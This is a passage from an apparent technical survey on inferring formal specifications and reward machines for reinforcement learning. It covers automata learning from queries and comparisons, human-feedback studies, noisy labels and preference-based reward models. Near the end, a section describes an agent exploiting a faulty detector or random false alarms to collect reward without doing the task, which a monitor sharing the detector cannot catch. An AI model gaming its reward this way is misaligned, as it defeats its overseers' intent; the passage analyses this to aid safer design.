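rounded up. If the automaton passes all these tests, then with probability at least 1 − δ it is wrong on at most a share ε of the traces. With both set to 0.05, the first proposal takes up to 74 traces and the second 88. In the task without decorations, a person would reject the first proposal almost immediately, because about half of all random five-step traces satisfy the task and the automaton rejects them all. Confirming the second would take all 88 judgements, more than five times as many as the 16 from which the software built it.

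The guarantee also depends on which traces are likely. Suppose an agent has to visit six objects in a fixed order, and random traces average five steps, each showing one of the six objects or an empty square. Only about 0.3% of these traces satisfy the task. An automaton that rejects everything is then wrong on 0.3% of traces, well within the permitted 5%, and has about an 80% chance of passing the first test. Longer random traces would reveal the error more often, but a person would then have to keep track of long sequences of events, and most of the sequences would be aimless.

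Many of these traces could not occur in the real office either. If the coffee station and the office are five steps apart, no agent can produce the trace co, so there is no recording to show and the person has to judge a list of symbols. In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) avoid this by having the agent find the answers itself, by trying to produce each trace and observing the reward. In two simulated worlds, this method reached optimal policies faster than three others. However, somebody must already have set up the reward, as with Abate and colleagues' method.

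### One wrong answer

Suppose the teacher in the first example makes one mistake and answers yes instead of no for the trace { }, {office}. The row for n changes from 0 0 to 0 1, which matches the row for c. The table is still closed and consistent, so nothing indicates a problem. In the resulting automaton, a step on an empty square counts as picking up coffee. An agent trained on it crosses an empty square, walks into the office and collects the reward.

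If the teacher notices the error and gives nno as a counterexample, the software adds rows but keeps the wrong entry. The smallest automaton that agrees with this entry and is right about every other trace has six states instead of three. The extra states are there only to recognise the trace { }, {office}, which the automaton still wrongly accepts. Random five-step traces would have exposed the three-state version about one time in five, but they can never expose the six-state one, because its only error is on a two-step trace.

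The standard remedy is to repeat each query and take the majority answer. The table shows the chance that every entry is right if each of the teacher's answers has an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

| Times each query is repeated | Coffee, then office (16 queries) | With the rule about decorations (61 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| asked once | 19% | 0.2% |
| asked three times | 63% | 18% |
| asked five times | 87% | 59% |

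Five rounds of 61 queries make 305 judgements, for a task that fits in a short formula.

In *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning*, Ferreira, Henry and colleagues (2023) reduce the repetition by storing all answers outside the learning algorithm. When a new answer contradicts an old one, their software keeps the more recent or more frequent answer and restarts the learner with the stored answers, so nobody has to answer the same queries again. This approach learned the correct model in 95.5% of more than 18,000 scenarios, compared with 79.5% for standard learners that rely on repetition.

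The teachers in this experiment were software systems with random output errors, not people. Such a system outputs something at every step, so two tests that begin in the same way can contradict each other. People who only say yes or no to whole traces can contradict themselves only if they judge the same trace twice. Otherwise some automaton fits all their answers, however many are wrong, so there is no conflict to detect.

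Ye and colleagues tested whether L* removes errors without any special measures. They took several hundred random automata, disturbed their answers in various ways and ran an optimised version of L* with random traces in place of equivalence queries. When the errors were random, the learned automaton was very often closer to the original than the disturbed answers were. This is consistent with the example of the single mistake, because Ye and colleagues measured closeness rather than requiring an exact match. They also limited the number of rounds, which keeps the automaton from growing indefinitely to fit every error.

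When the errors followed a pattern, the learned automaton was closer to the disturbed answers than to the original. This result is the more worrying one for human teachers. Occasional wrong clicks are random errors, but a person who has misunderstood the question makes the same error every time, so asking five times doesn't help. If the teacher wrongly believes that visiting the office first is fine, L* will learn an automaton that allows it.

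### Comparisons instead of verdicts

People may find it easier to say which of two runs is better than to judge each one. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents Remap, a version of L* that replaces membership queries with preference queries. The teacher says which of two traces is better, or that they are equally good.

Remap fills the table with variables because a comparison doesn't reveal whether an entry is 0 or 1. In the coffee task, it starts with one variable each for the empty trace, n, c and o. The teacher finds all four equally good, so Remap merges the variables into one, x. A constraint solver may then set x to 0 or 1. If it chooses 0, Remap proposes an automaton that rejects everything, and the teacher returns the counterexample co with its correct value, 1. Further comparisons show that co is better than the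 traces in x, so it belongs to a second variable y, with y > x, and the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. From here on, Remap tests whether the table is closed and consistent as L* does, but compares variables instead of numbers.

Merging keeps the number of variables no larger than the number of possible outputs. Remap sorts the traces to save queries. For example, if the trace co is better than n, and n is as good as o, it can skip the query comparing co and o.

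Hsiung and colleagues prove that Remap finds the smallest correct machine. If this machine has n states and v possible output values, and no counterexample is longer than m steps, then Remap needs

- at most n + v − 1 equivalence queries;
- a number of preference queries that grows no faster than m·n² · ln(m·n²).

For the coffee task without decorations, the first limit is four. If random traces replace the equivalence queries, the result is approximately correct with high probability, in the same sense as for L*.

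Hsiung and colleagues tested Remap on 14 reward machines, four for tasks in the office gridworld and ten for crafting tasks. With exact equivalence queries it always found the right machine. With random traces it found it more often as the number of traces per query rose, and the trained agents lost less and less reward compared with agents that had the true machine. For a table with N different traces, the number of comparisons in the exact version was close to

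0.2114 · N · ln N.

A table with 1,000 traces would take about 1,460 comparisons, while L* would take 1,000 membership queries. The formula applies only to large tables. It gives 10 comparisons for the 17 traces of the coffee example, but linking 17 traces to each other takes at least 16.

Comparisons therefore don't reduce the number of questions. They could still be worthwhile if people answer them more reliably, but these experiments can't show that, because the teacher was a program with access to the true reward machine. It never contradicted itself, and it gave the correct value of every counterexample. When there are only two values, a person can give the correct one just by saying that the learner's is wrong. With graded rewards, the person would have to state that a trace is worth 0.6 and not 1, and comparisons were meant to spare people from giving such numbers.

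Remap also requires the teacher to find all successful deliveries equally good. A person who likes quick service would prefer co to cno, and cno to cnno. These answers are sensible, but they require three different values for traces that should all have the value 1, so the solver finds no solution. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent answers and more realistic models of preference to future work.

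### Combining comparisons with verdicts

Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, allow the preference for quick service. (This is Ameesh Shah, not the Ankit Shah of the table-setting studies.) They assume only that the teacher never prefers a failure to a success. If the teacher finds trace y at least as good as trace x, then

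φ(x) ≤ φ(y),

where φ gives 1 for traces that satisfy the specification and 0 for the rest. An answer that y is better thus rules out every specification that x satisfies and y violates. The teacher can also answer that two traces are incomparable, which rules out nothing.

This assumption is easier to meet, but it makes each comparison less informative. Suppose a person compares "coffee, then office" with "office, then coffee", and three specifications are still possible.

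| Answer | Coffee must come first | Office must come first | Any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| "coffee, then office" is better | possible | ruled out | possible |
| equally good | ruled out | ruled out | possible |
| incomparable | possible | possible | possible |

No answer rules out "any order", since a person who accepts both orders may still prefer one. Another comparison could rule it out, but only if the person finds the wrong order no better than, say, staying in the corridor. A single membership query about "office, then coffee" is enough to determine whether the order matters. Neither comparisons nor successful demonstrations, however many there are, can rule out a specification that every trace satisfies.

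The software therefore uses both kinds of query. It picks two specifications that are still possible, finds traces on which they differ, and selects one membership query and one comparison that promise to rule out the most. It then weighs cost against progress with the formula

(cost of this query / cost of the more expensive kind) · (share of specifications that would remain).

If a membership query counts as twice the effort of a comparison and would leave 50% of the specifications, its value is 1 · 0.5 = 0.5. A comparison that would leave 80% has the value 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4, so it is the better choice because its value is lower. The software also adapts to the teacher's past answers, asking for fewer comparisons if the teacher keeps answering "incomparable".

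One test task was the grid on which a wet robot has to dry off before recharging. Shah and colleagues report that additional comparisons could replace many membership queries, and that the balance depends on how burdensome each kind of query is. Whether this is a good exchange depends on the person answering. They cite earlier studies in which people were less prone to error when making comparisons than when giving yes-or-no labels, though each comparison provided less information.

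Comparisons also let the software detect that an answer is wrong without repeating a question. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one answer must be wrong. Shah and colleagues' method finds and ignores such contradictory answers, as long as there are not too many. Remap would rarely detect them, since it sorts the traces and so avoids asking questions whose answers follow from earlier ones.

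### Learning from comparisons that somebody has already made

Sometimes the software can't ask questions and has only a fixed collection of comparisons. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) infers a preference automaton from such a collection. Each state of the automaton has a rank instead of being marked as accepting or rejecting, and a separate diagram shows which ranks are better than others.

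In their example, a bee robot pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its owner most wants it to pollinate the tulips first and then at least one other kind. The worst outcomes are pollinating nothing, only daisies or only orchids. In between are "only tulips" and "two kinds, but not tulips first", which the owner considers incomparable. A reward machine can't represent this because it scores outcomes with numbers, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. In the office, a person might likewise be unable to rank "coffee and a broken vase" against "no coffee and no damage", and with a preference automaton they wouldn't have to.

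Finding a small preference automaton is computationally hard. Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether one with at most k states fits a given collection of comparisons is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the input. Their proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, finding a small ordinary automaton that accepts some given traces and rejects others. They translate it into comparisons by declaring all accepted traces equally good, all rejected traces equally good, and every accepted trace better than every rejected one. Any method that could always find small preference automata quickly would therefore also solve the original problem quickly.

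Their own algorithm first works out the order of the ranks, then arranges the traces in a tree that branches wherever two traces differ, and merges branches that can be the same state. It finds the smallest correct automaton if the collection is what they call a characteristic sample. In the classical theory of automata learning, such a sample contains traces that reach every state and use every arrow of the smallest automaton, along with evidence that distinguishes any two states. Here the comparisons must also establish how the ranks are related.

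For the coffee task, the traces c and n both fail, so comparing them doesn't show that they lead to different states, but comparing co with no does. If the collection doesn't include this comparison or a similar one, the algorithm may merge *has coffee* with *no coffee*. Since the definition refers to the automaton that the algorithm is meant to find, nobody can check in advance whether the collection is good enough. Rahmani and Fu name active questioning as future work.

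Less has to be learned from comparisons if an engineer writes the formula in advance. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, start from a formula in weighted STL, in which numbers express how much each part matters. Their software learns only these weights from comparisons, rankings or demonstrations, and it guarantees safety while doing so. Someone still has to write the rule against touching the vases, but a person could then convey how to balance speed against distance from them without putting that rule at risk.

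### Feedback from real people

Few of these methods have had human teachers. One exception is *Human Feedback Guided Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Temporal Tasks*, a 2025 workshop paper by Smith and Wang, in which people compared pairs of an agent's runs in MiniGrid. The software used their answers to build a weighted finite automaton, whose transitions have numerical weights that combine into a score for the whole trace. The automaton tracked the agent's progress and supplied additional rewards, and the agent learned tasks with a fixed order of steps that it otherwise failed to learn. *WFA-IRL* (2021) had built automata of this type from sets of 32 expert demonstrations and 128 failed runs from random exploration. Comparisons can provide information about failures without a separate set of failed runs, because the worse run in a pair may be a failure. Smith and Wang's case study is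 an encouraging first test, but it doesn't establish how many comparisons people would have to make for larger tasks. Other methods, such as *RLAF* (2025), generate the comparisons from an existing automaton and need no people.

The most detailed evidence about human teachers is older and concerns ratings of single moves. In *Teaching a Robot Tasks of Arbitrary Complexity via Human Feedback* (Wang, Trimbach and colleagues, 2020), a person clicked "nice move" or "bad move" after every move of a simulated robot, and the robot inferred an LTL formula from these ratings. The approach was inspired by dog training, in which a trainer teaches simple tricks first and combines them later.

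The person teaches a complex task as a series of lessons. For the coffee task, the lessons might be

1. F coffee
2. F office
3. F(coffee ∧ F office)
4. G ¬decoration
5. F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration

The person describes each lesson in English and never sees the formulas. In each lesson, the robot considers only formulas it can build from earlier ones with a fixed set of templates, such as putting "eventually" in front or joining two formulas with "and". It chooses moves that about half of the remaining formulas recommend, so that either rating is informative.

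A formula gets a strike each time it disagrees with a rating, but the robot doesn't discard it for good. At the end of the lesson, the robot keeps the formula with the fewest strikes. If the trainer makes at most e mistakes, a formula with e + 1 strikes must be wrong, because mistakes can explain only e of them. After 2e + 1 tests, every wrong formula has at least e + 1 strikes and the right one has at most e. When the robot tests one formula at a time, it can tolerate an error rate below 1/(2m), where m is the number of moves in a test. For tests of ten moves, the limit is 5%.

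Wang and colleagues recruited two groups of 20 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The robot moved on a five-by-five grid with a table, a chair, a charger and a fridge. The first group taught four simple tasks, each in a single lesson. The second group taught complex missions, such as patrolling between the table and the fridge, and had to divide them into lessons themselves.

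Across all sessions, 4,739 of 14,505 ratings (32.7%) were wrong, yet at least 60% of participants succeeded on each of the five missions. In 63.4% of cases, the person's lessons were enough to build the mission with the robot's templates, and some of the other missions succeeded anyway. The method tolerates wrong ratings partly because each rating counts for or against many formulas at once, so a wrong one rarely decides a lesson. In L*, a wrong answer fills an entry for which there is no other evidence. L* also allows every possible automaton, including those that fit the mistake exactly, whereas the robot compares only the formulas its templates produce.

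Some of the 4,739 errors may not have been careless. The researchers translated the participants' descriptions into LTL and counted a rating as wrong if it disagreed with the formula. The hardest of the simple tasks was "start at the fridge and stay there", or G *fridge*. Participants sometimes placed the robot elsewhere and praised it for walking towards the fridge. This is a natural way to teach the task, but G *fridge* is already false if the robot starts anywhere else, so the lesson failed. The participants meant something like "go to the fridge and then stay there", which is F G *fridge*.

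People also differed in how well they chose the situations to rate. Those who successfully taught at least three of the four simple tasks picked up the robot and put it on another square 21 times on average, compared with 9 times for the others. For the second group, Wang and colleagues had the robot move to a new square by itself whenever several formulas were still possible.

In simulations, Wang and colleagues also compared their method with TAMER and COACH, two algorithms that learn from ratings without inferring a formula. Both needed far more ratings for the simple tasks, especially when a third of the ratings were wrong, and neither learned any of the complex missions. But Wang and colleagues' method learned those missions through a series of lessons, which may explain its success as much as the formulas do.

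Wang and colleagues also used a generous measure of success, counting a mission as learned if an ideal trainer would approve at least 90% of the robot's moves. By this measure, "go to the charger, but don't touch the table on the way" and "go to the charger" are 98% similar, because they call for nearly the same moves everywhere. A robot that missed the table rule could count as a success even though it would bump into the table on some routes.

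## Training when the specification or its labels may be wrong

A formula can be wrong when training starts, even after people have read it, tested it and answered questions about it. A designer can limit the damage by giving the formula less influence over the agent's final behaviour. Even a correct formula can lead to the wrong behaviour if a detector reports the wrong propositions, so the agent also needs a way to handle unreliable labels.

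### Objective, constraint or advice

A formula can play one of three roles in training:

- as the **objective**, it alone determines the reward;
- as a **hard constraint**, it rules out some behaviour, and a separate reward determines what the agent pursues within those limits;
- as **advice**, it influences what the agent tries first, and a separate reward defines success.

Suppose the separate reward is correct and gives 1 for delivering coffee without breaking a decoration. The table shows what two mistaken formulas do in each role. The first is the coffee formula without "always". The second is meant to make the agent leave the coffee station promptly, but it lacks the X ("next") operator and so bans the agent from the station altogether.

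| Formula | As objective | As hard constraint | As advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ ¬decoration | breaks a vase if one is on the shortest route | delivers safely | delivers safely |
| G(coffee → ¬coffee) | never visits the station | can't deliver, so it earns nothing | avoids the station at first, but eventually delivers |

The weak formula is harmless in the last two roles only because the separate reward protects the vases. But people often add a constraint because the reward lacks something. If the reward is 1 for any delivery, leaving out "always" leads to broken vases in all three roles. Even the correct formula, used as advice, wouldn't save a vase on the shortest route, because the reward favours the shortcut.

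*The Actor-Advisor* (2019), a paper on advice about single actions, makes a similar distinction. The agent can learn to ignore advice that leaves every action some probability, but it must obey a directive, which gives one action a probability of 1. Suppose the advice gives a move towards the coffee station a probability of 0.1 and a move away 0.9, and the agent has learned to prefer the station with probability 0.99. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the move towards the station a probability of 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.009), or about 92%. If the advice had given that move a probability of 0, the agent would never make it, whatever it had learned.

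### Advice that changes the order of exploration

In *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Toro Icarte and others used LTL formulas as advice for a model-based agent, which learns what each action does in each state and plans with the resulting model. The agent tracks its progress through the advice with automata and, when exploring, prefers actions that seem to bring it closer to satisfying the advice. The reward still determines which policy is best.

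On a floor of 100 squares, an agent with four moves that always have the same effect can learn the whole floor by trying each of the 400 combinations of square and move once. It may find a delivery after a few dozen tries if the advice is F(coffee ∧ F office), but it may need nearly all 400 if the advice is to avoid the coffee station. Either way, it ends up with the same model and the same best policy.

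The experiments used deterministic grid worlds like this one. Good advice reduced the exploration needed to find a satisfactory or optimal policy, and the method was robust to incomplete or misleading advice. The guarantee requires the agent to keep exploring wherever a better policy might exist, even if that means going against the advice. An agent with the advice G ¬decoration may therefore still step on a vase during training. This does no harm in a simulator, but for a real robot with fragile surroundings, a constraint is safer than advice if the constraint is correct.

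Neider and others extended the idea to rewards that depend on the past, in *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment* (2021). Here the agent doesn't know the reward machine and has to infer it from the rewards it receives. The person supplies one or more automata that express what they believe about rewarded traces, such as "nothing earns a reward before a visit to the coffee station". The method works roughly as follows:

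1. Software finds a reward machine that fits both the advice and the rewards observed so far.
2. The agent trains with this machine.
3. If a run earns a different reward from the one the machine predicts, the software adds that run to its evidence and looks for a new machine.
4. If a run contradicts the advice itself, for example by earning a reward without a visit to the station, the software drops that piece of advice.

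Advice is compatible with the true reward machine if it accepts every trace that ends with a positive reward. Incomplete advice can still help, since an automaton that describes only the coffee station already excludes many candidate machines. The method converges to an optimal policy even when the advice is wrong, because the observed rewards override it. In the experiments, well-chosen advice reduced the number of training steps and cut the time to compute the reward machine by up to two orders of magnitude.

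Wrong advice does more damage when nothing can override it. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) lets people tell an L*-style learner that certain traces are equivalent, so the software can infer some answers without asking the teacher. If someone wrongly declares that the order of visits doesn't matter, the software infers from the successful trace {coffee}, {office} that {office}, {coffee} also succeeds. According to the paper, wrong advice can prevent the learner from finding the right automaton. The software saves questions by accepting this advice without checking it, whereas the reinforcement-learning methods keep comparing the advice they receive with the reward.

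### Restraining specifications

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo and others, 2019), named after a *Star Wars* device that controls droids, studies formulas as limits on a learning agent. The agent has its own sensors and reward, and a separate authority writes LTLf formulas about features the agent may not be able to sense. In the office, the robot might know only its position, while the building's cameras detect broken decorations.

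As with a reward machine, the agent observes the state of the formula's automaton, and it receives an additional reward when it satisfies the formula. Its own sensors don't need to include the authority's detectors, but they must let it tell situations apart well enough to act on the restriction. If somebody moves the vases every day and the robot can't see them, it can't learn to walk around them, whatever the reward.

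Because the restriction works through a reward, the agent conforms as far as the rewards make this worthwhile. Suppose the agent's own reward is 1 for any delivery. The safe route takes nine steps and a shortcut through a vase takes seven. The authority adds a reward b at the moment of delivery if no vase has broken. With γ = 0.9, the returns are

- safe route: 0.9⁸ · (1 + b) ≈ 0.43 · (1 + b)
- shortcut: 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

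The safe route is better only if b is above about 0.23, so with b = 0.2 the agent breaks the vase even though the formula is correct. But being able to violate the formula helps when the formula is wrong. If the authority offers 0.3 for satisfying G(coffee → ¬coffee), the agent gives up that reward and delivers the coffee, whereas under a hard constraint it would deliver nothing.

### Rules drawn on a map

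Someone who restricts a robot's movements may not realise how much this slows it down. *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020) lets people draw traffic rules for a transport robot and then revise them by comparing routes. Users could mark one-way and two-way roads, areas to avoid and speed limits on a map of an industrial facility, and did not have to say how important each rule was.

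The software assigns each rule a hidden weight, measured in seconds. The cost of a path P is

C(P) = t(P) + Σₖ wₖ · φₖ(P),

where t(P) is the travel time, wₖ is the weight of rule k, and φₖ(P) is the number of map segments on P to which the rule applies. Weights are positive for violations and negative for using a road in the right direction. At first the software gives violations such high weights that the robot obeys every rule wherever it can. It then shows the user the current best path for a trip and an alternative, with the duration and the violated rules for each.

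Suppose the alternative crosses five segments of an area the robot should avoid and saves 20 seconds. If the user chooses it, the rule's weight w satisfies 5w ≤ 20, so w is at most four seconds per segment. If the user rejects it, w is at least four. Each answer narrows the range of possible weights and can change the robot's routes on other trips the user has not seen. To limit the risk of unwanted changes, the final specification uses the highest weights still compatible with the answers.

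Thirty-one people tested the system in a simulated facility, and 24 of them belonged to an engineering faculty. Each person drew between 10 and 38 rules and then made at most 20 comparisons. All but one accepted at least one alternative. On average, users accepted the alternative in 44% of comparisons and replaced the original route on 62% of the trips they saw.

The robot's trips initially took 1.81 times as long as they would have without rules. After the comparisons, this ratio fell to 1.55, and its standard deviation across users fell from 0.43 to 0.22. The slowest specifications improved most. The robot also became less predictable because it had more routes to choose from.

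These results don't show that the revised rules came closer to what people wanted. A robot that starts by obeying every rule will usually get faster once people accept some violations, and the study had no comparison group. Participants' average ratings of how well they had specified the robot's behaviour stayed between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10 throughout. The instructions described the rules as "meant to guide the robot's behaviour", so some participants may have meant them as guidance from the start.

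Some users rejected a route because it broke both a minor and a major rule, but they couldn't tell the software that they would have accepted the minor violation alone. Almost half of the users wanted to edit their rules during the comparisons, but the method can only weaken rules that users have already drawn, not add new ones.

### A single wrong label

All of these methods assume that software can detect when the agent has broken a rule or completed part of the task. Suppose the detector for *coffee* has a 5% chance of being wrong at each time step, independently of the other steps. The chance that it makes no mistakes in 20 time steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

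How much a mistake matters depends on the state of the reward machine.

| Mistake | Effect |
|---|---|
| misses *coffee* at the station | the machine stays in *no coffee*, and the delivery earns nothing |
| reports *coffee* in an empty corridor | the machine moves to *has coffee*, and an empty-handed visit to the office earns 1 |
| reports *decoration* on a safe square | the machine moves to *failed* and stays there |
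| misses a broken decoration | the run still counts as a success |

If an agent fails to detect the coffee, which happens on only 5% of visits to the station, its machine state stays wrong unless it returns there. A "never" rule is more vulnerable, because one false alarm at any step breaks it. If the detector for *decoration* gives a false alarm on 5% of steps, about 64% of safe 20-step runs end in *failed*.

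A detector can also be accurate overall but unreliable when it reports something rare. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give an example with a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time. The floor has 108 squares, two of them with coffee. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the floor, the sensor fires correctly 198 times and falsely 106 times. When it fires, the chance that the agent is at a coffee station is therefore 198/304, or about 65%. With a sensor that is right 95% of the time, the chance drops to 26%.

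### Keeping several machine states in mind

Like the agents in RM-VLM, an agent can assign a probability to each machine state instead of committing to one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, compared three ways of working out the current state:

- a **single guess**, which treats the detector's most likely labels as true and follows the machine's arrows;
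- **independent updating**, which keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it with the label probabilities at every step;
- **temporal dependency modelling**, which estimates the state probabilities from the whole history and can take into account that errors are related.

In the coffee task, if we ignore the office and the decorations, independent updating gives

P(has coffee now) = P(has coffee before) + P(no coffee before) · p,

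where p is the probability of *coffee* at this step. If the 99% sensor fires, the probability rises from almost 0 to 0.65. If the agent stays where it is and the sensor fires again, it rises to 0.88, and after a third reading to 0.96. But if something about that square makes the sensor fire every time, the later readings contain no new information and the probability should stay at 0.65.

Li and colleagues trained agents on several tasks in which such errors mattered. In one, a robot had to take gold to a depot but couldn't reliably tell it from iron pyrite. In another, a vehicle with only a forward-facing camera had to fetch a package without running a red light. In a third, a cleaning robot had to make sure three chores were done before it left the house, though some might already be done when it arrived.

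| Task | Single guess | Independent updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| gold | digs up pyrite and takes it to the depot | digs repeatedly in the same place | digs in several places |
| traffic light | reverses through the junction, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| kitchen | does the chores | wanders around outside the kitchen | does the chores |

The vehicle can't see the light while reversing, and a red light is usually less than 50% likely, so the single guess is always "not red". In the kitchen task, each chore has a one-third chance of being done at the start. Independent updating treats every step outside the kitchen as a new one-third chance that the chore is done, so after t steps it puts the probability at 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. This reaches 98% after ten steps, although the robot has seen nothing.

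Temporal dependency modelling worked well in every environment and performed nearly as well as an agent with perfect labels. An agent with a memory but no reward machine made little progress. However, outside the gold task, temporal dependency modelling needed a network trained on 2,000 recorded episodes with the true machine states. The network works only for that machine, so a new task would need new training data. The other two methods can use a general detector. In the traffic-light task, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o, given no examples, detected propositions nearly as well as a purpose-built classifier.

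### Learning the machine from unreliable labels

The agents in these experiments had the correct reward machine. Prob-IRM, a 2026 method by Parac and colleagues, learns the machine as well. After each run, the agent has a probability for every proposition at every step, and software uses these probabilities to sample ten possible traces. If the probability of *coffee* at the station was 0.65, six or seven of the ten will typically include it there. A logic-learning program then searches for a machine that explains these traces, but it may leave some unexplained if doing so makes the machine simpler. Traces that come up often carry more weight, so an isolated sensor error rarely adds a state to the machine.

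The agent trains with the current machine until the machine's predictions about how runs end become too inaccurate, and then the software learns a new one. The labels within a run can be wrong, but the method requires reliable information about whether each run succeeded, failed or was unfinished. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide this.

In the main experiments, one important sensor was unreliable (two in the coffee-and-mail task), and its detections were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. Prob-IRM learned to deliver coffee, and to deliver both coffee and mail, about as well as an agent with a hand-written reward machine, though it needed more training. An older method that assumes perfect labels worked well in the office without noise but much worse with noise. When the task was to patrol four locations, Prob-IRM was reliable with detections that were right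 90% of the time, but not always at 80%.

When detections were right 80% of the time, performance was high for sequences of up to three locations, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. If all five detections have to be right, only about a third (0.8⁵) of successful runs give a correct record. When Parac and colleagues replaced the artificial sensors with trained classifiers, both Prob-IRM and the agent with the hand-written machine settled on suboptimal behaviour. The decoration classifier was the worst, with an average F1 score of 0.59, where 1 would mean no missed decorations and no false alarms.

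The agent receives rewards for partial progress based on its belief. If Φ(u) is the potential of machine state u and b(u) is its probability, the potential of the belief is

Φ(b) = Σᵤ b(u) · Φ(u).

The 2024 version of the method, *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, already used this rule. Like other potential-based shaping, the rule leaves the best policies unchanged, so it can't correct a reward that comes from wrong labels.

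Another approach is to improve the detector during training. According to Parac and colleagues, Verginis and others (2024) keep one estimate of the labelling function for learning the reward machine and another that they refine as the agent revisits places. When the two estimates differ too much, the algorithm relearns the reward machine. This approach is harder to use when the agent rarely returns to exactly the same state, as with a robot arm. Shehab and colleagues point out that methods for noisy labels also assume somebody has already supplied a detector.

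### When a faulty detector pays

An agent can satisfy the formula and still fail the task if its reward comes from a faulty detector. Suppose a brown poster hangs next to the corridor, two steps from the start and one step from the office, and the camera-based detector mistakes it for a coffee station. The agent walks past the poster and into the office. Its reported trace is

{ }, {coffee}, {office}

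The formula F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration is true of this trace. The agent earns its reward on the third step, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81, compared with 0.43 for a real delivery in nine steps. The optimal policy is to use the poster, and more training only makes the agent do so more consistently. The detector can be right on 99 of 100 squares and still cause this failure, because the agent goes to the one square where the detector is wrong.

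An agent can also exploit random errors. If the detector falsely reports *coffee* on 5% of steps and the agent can observe the machine state, it can wait next to the office until a false alarm moves the machine to *has coffee*. This strategy has a value of about 0.31 from the start. Fetching the coffee is better on the usual floor, but if a delivery took 30 steps, its value would be only about 0.05 and waiting would be better.

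The pyrite and kitchen failures have a different cause: the agents acted on wrong beliefs about the machine state. Li and colleagues gave their agents the true rewards during training, so neither useless strategy earned the reward for completing the task. If the rewards had been based on the agents' beliefs, the cleaning robot would have earned them by wandering around outside the kitchen.

Prob-IRM calculates the agent's reward at each step from beliefs, as the increase in the probability of *done* minus the increase in the probability of *failed*. Parac and colleagues acknowledge that repeated readings can inflate these probabilities, but they saw little practical effect in their experiments. However, when all three sensors in the coffee task were unreliable, small probabilities of having finished added up over a run and could end it too early. The learned machine performed better than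 the correct hand-written one because it accumulated these probabilities more slowly.

Checks on the formula can't reveal the poster problem, and neither can a monitor that uses the same detector. Agents can exploit errors in a learned reward model in a similar way, but here a person can test the suspect proposition by itself, by looking at the images from the places where the trained agent triggered *coffee*. Testing the detector on random squares would be less effective, because the agent may spend most of its time near the poster, while a random sample may miss it.

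## Formal specifications compared with reward models learned from preferences

People can train a reward model by picking the better of two recordings of an agent's behavior, without listing propositions or writing a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this works for video games and simulated robots with many joints.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

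Their system runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward that a neural network predicts.
2. The software cuts the agent's behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and shows pairs of them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls them equally good or says they can't be compared.
3. The software trains the reward network on all the answers so far.

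To learn from the answers, the software needs a formula that relates rewards to choices. For two clips σ₁ and σ₂, it predicts

P(the person prefers σ₁) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over the steps of each clip. If R₁ is 3 and R₂ is 2, the predicted probability is e³/(e³ + e²), or about 0.73. Sums of 103 and 102 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Training changes the network so that the choices people actually made become more probable. People sometimes slip even when the better clip is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues also assume that 10% of the answers are random. This lowers the 0.73 to 0.9 · 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71.

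Agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500 comparisons, agents learned a good deal in most of seven Atari games, but they never got past the first level of *Qbert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. People took three to five seconds per comparison and 30 minutes to five hours per task. Each result with human comparisons comes from a single training run.

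### Fewer and better questions

Later researchers combined comparisons with other information. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) gave the agent several human demonstrations before training began. Recent robot studies use far fewer comparisons. In *CRED*'s user study (2026), each participant made six comparisons per task, and the researchers then used the learned rewards on physical robots.

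In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) focus preference comparisons on whatever a person's demonstrations conveyed poorly. Their reward is a weighted sum of measurable features. For a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee, the relevant features are the distances to a laptop, the table and a person, and how upright the cup is. Other features, for objects such as an apple, are irrelevant.

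Someone demonstrating this task may keep the cup upright every time but pay little attention to the distance from the person. An earlier method from the same group detects which features a teacher neglected, and a language model identifies the irrelevant ones. The software then

- keeps what it learned about the well-taught features;
- discards what it inferred about the neglected ones;
- sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero.

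It picks the comparisons that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most, so the two recordings differ mainly in the neglected features. It can also name the feature it is uncertain about and ask the person to concentrate on that.

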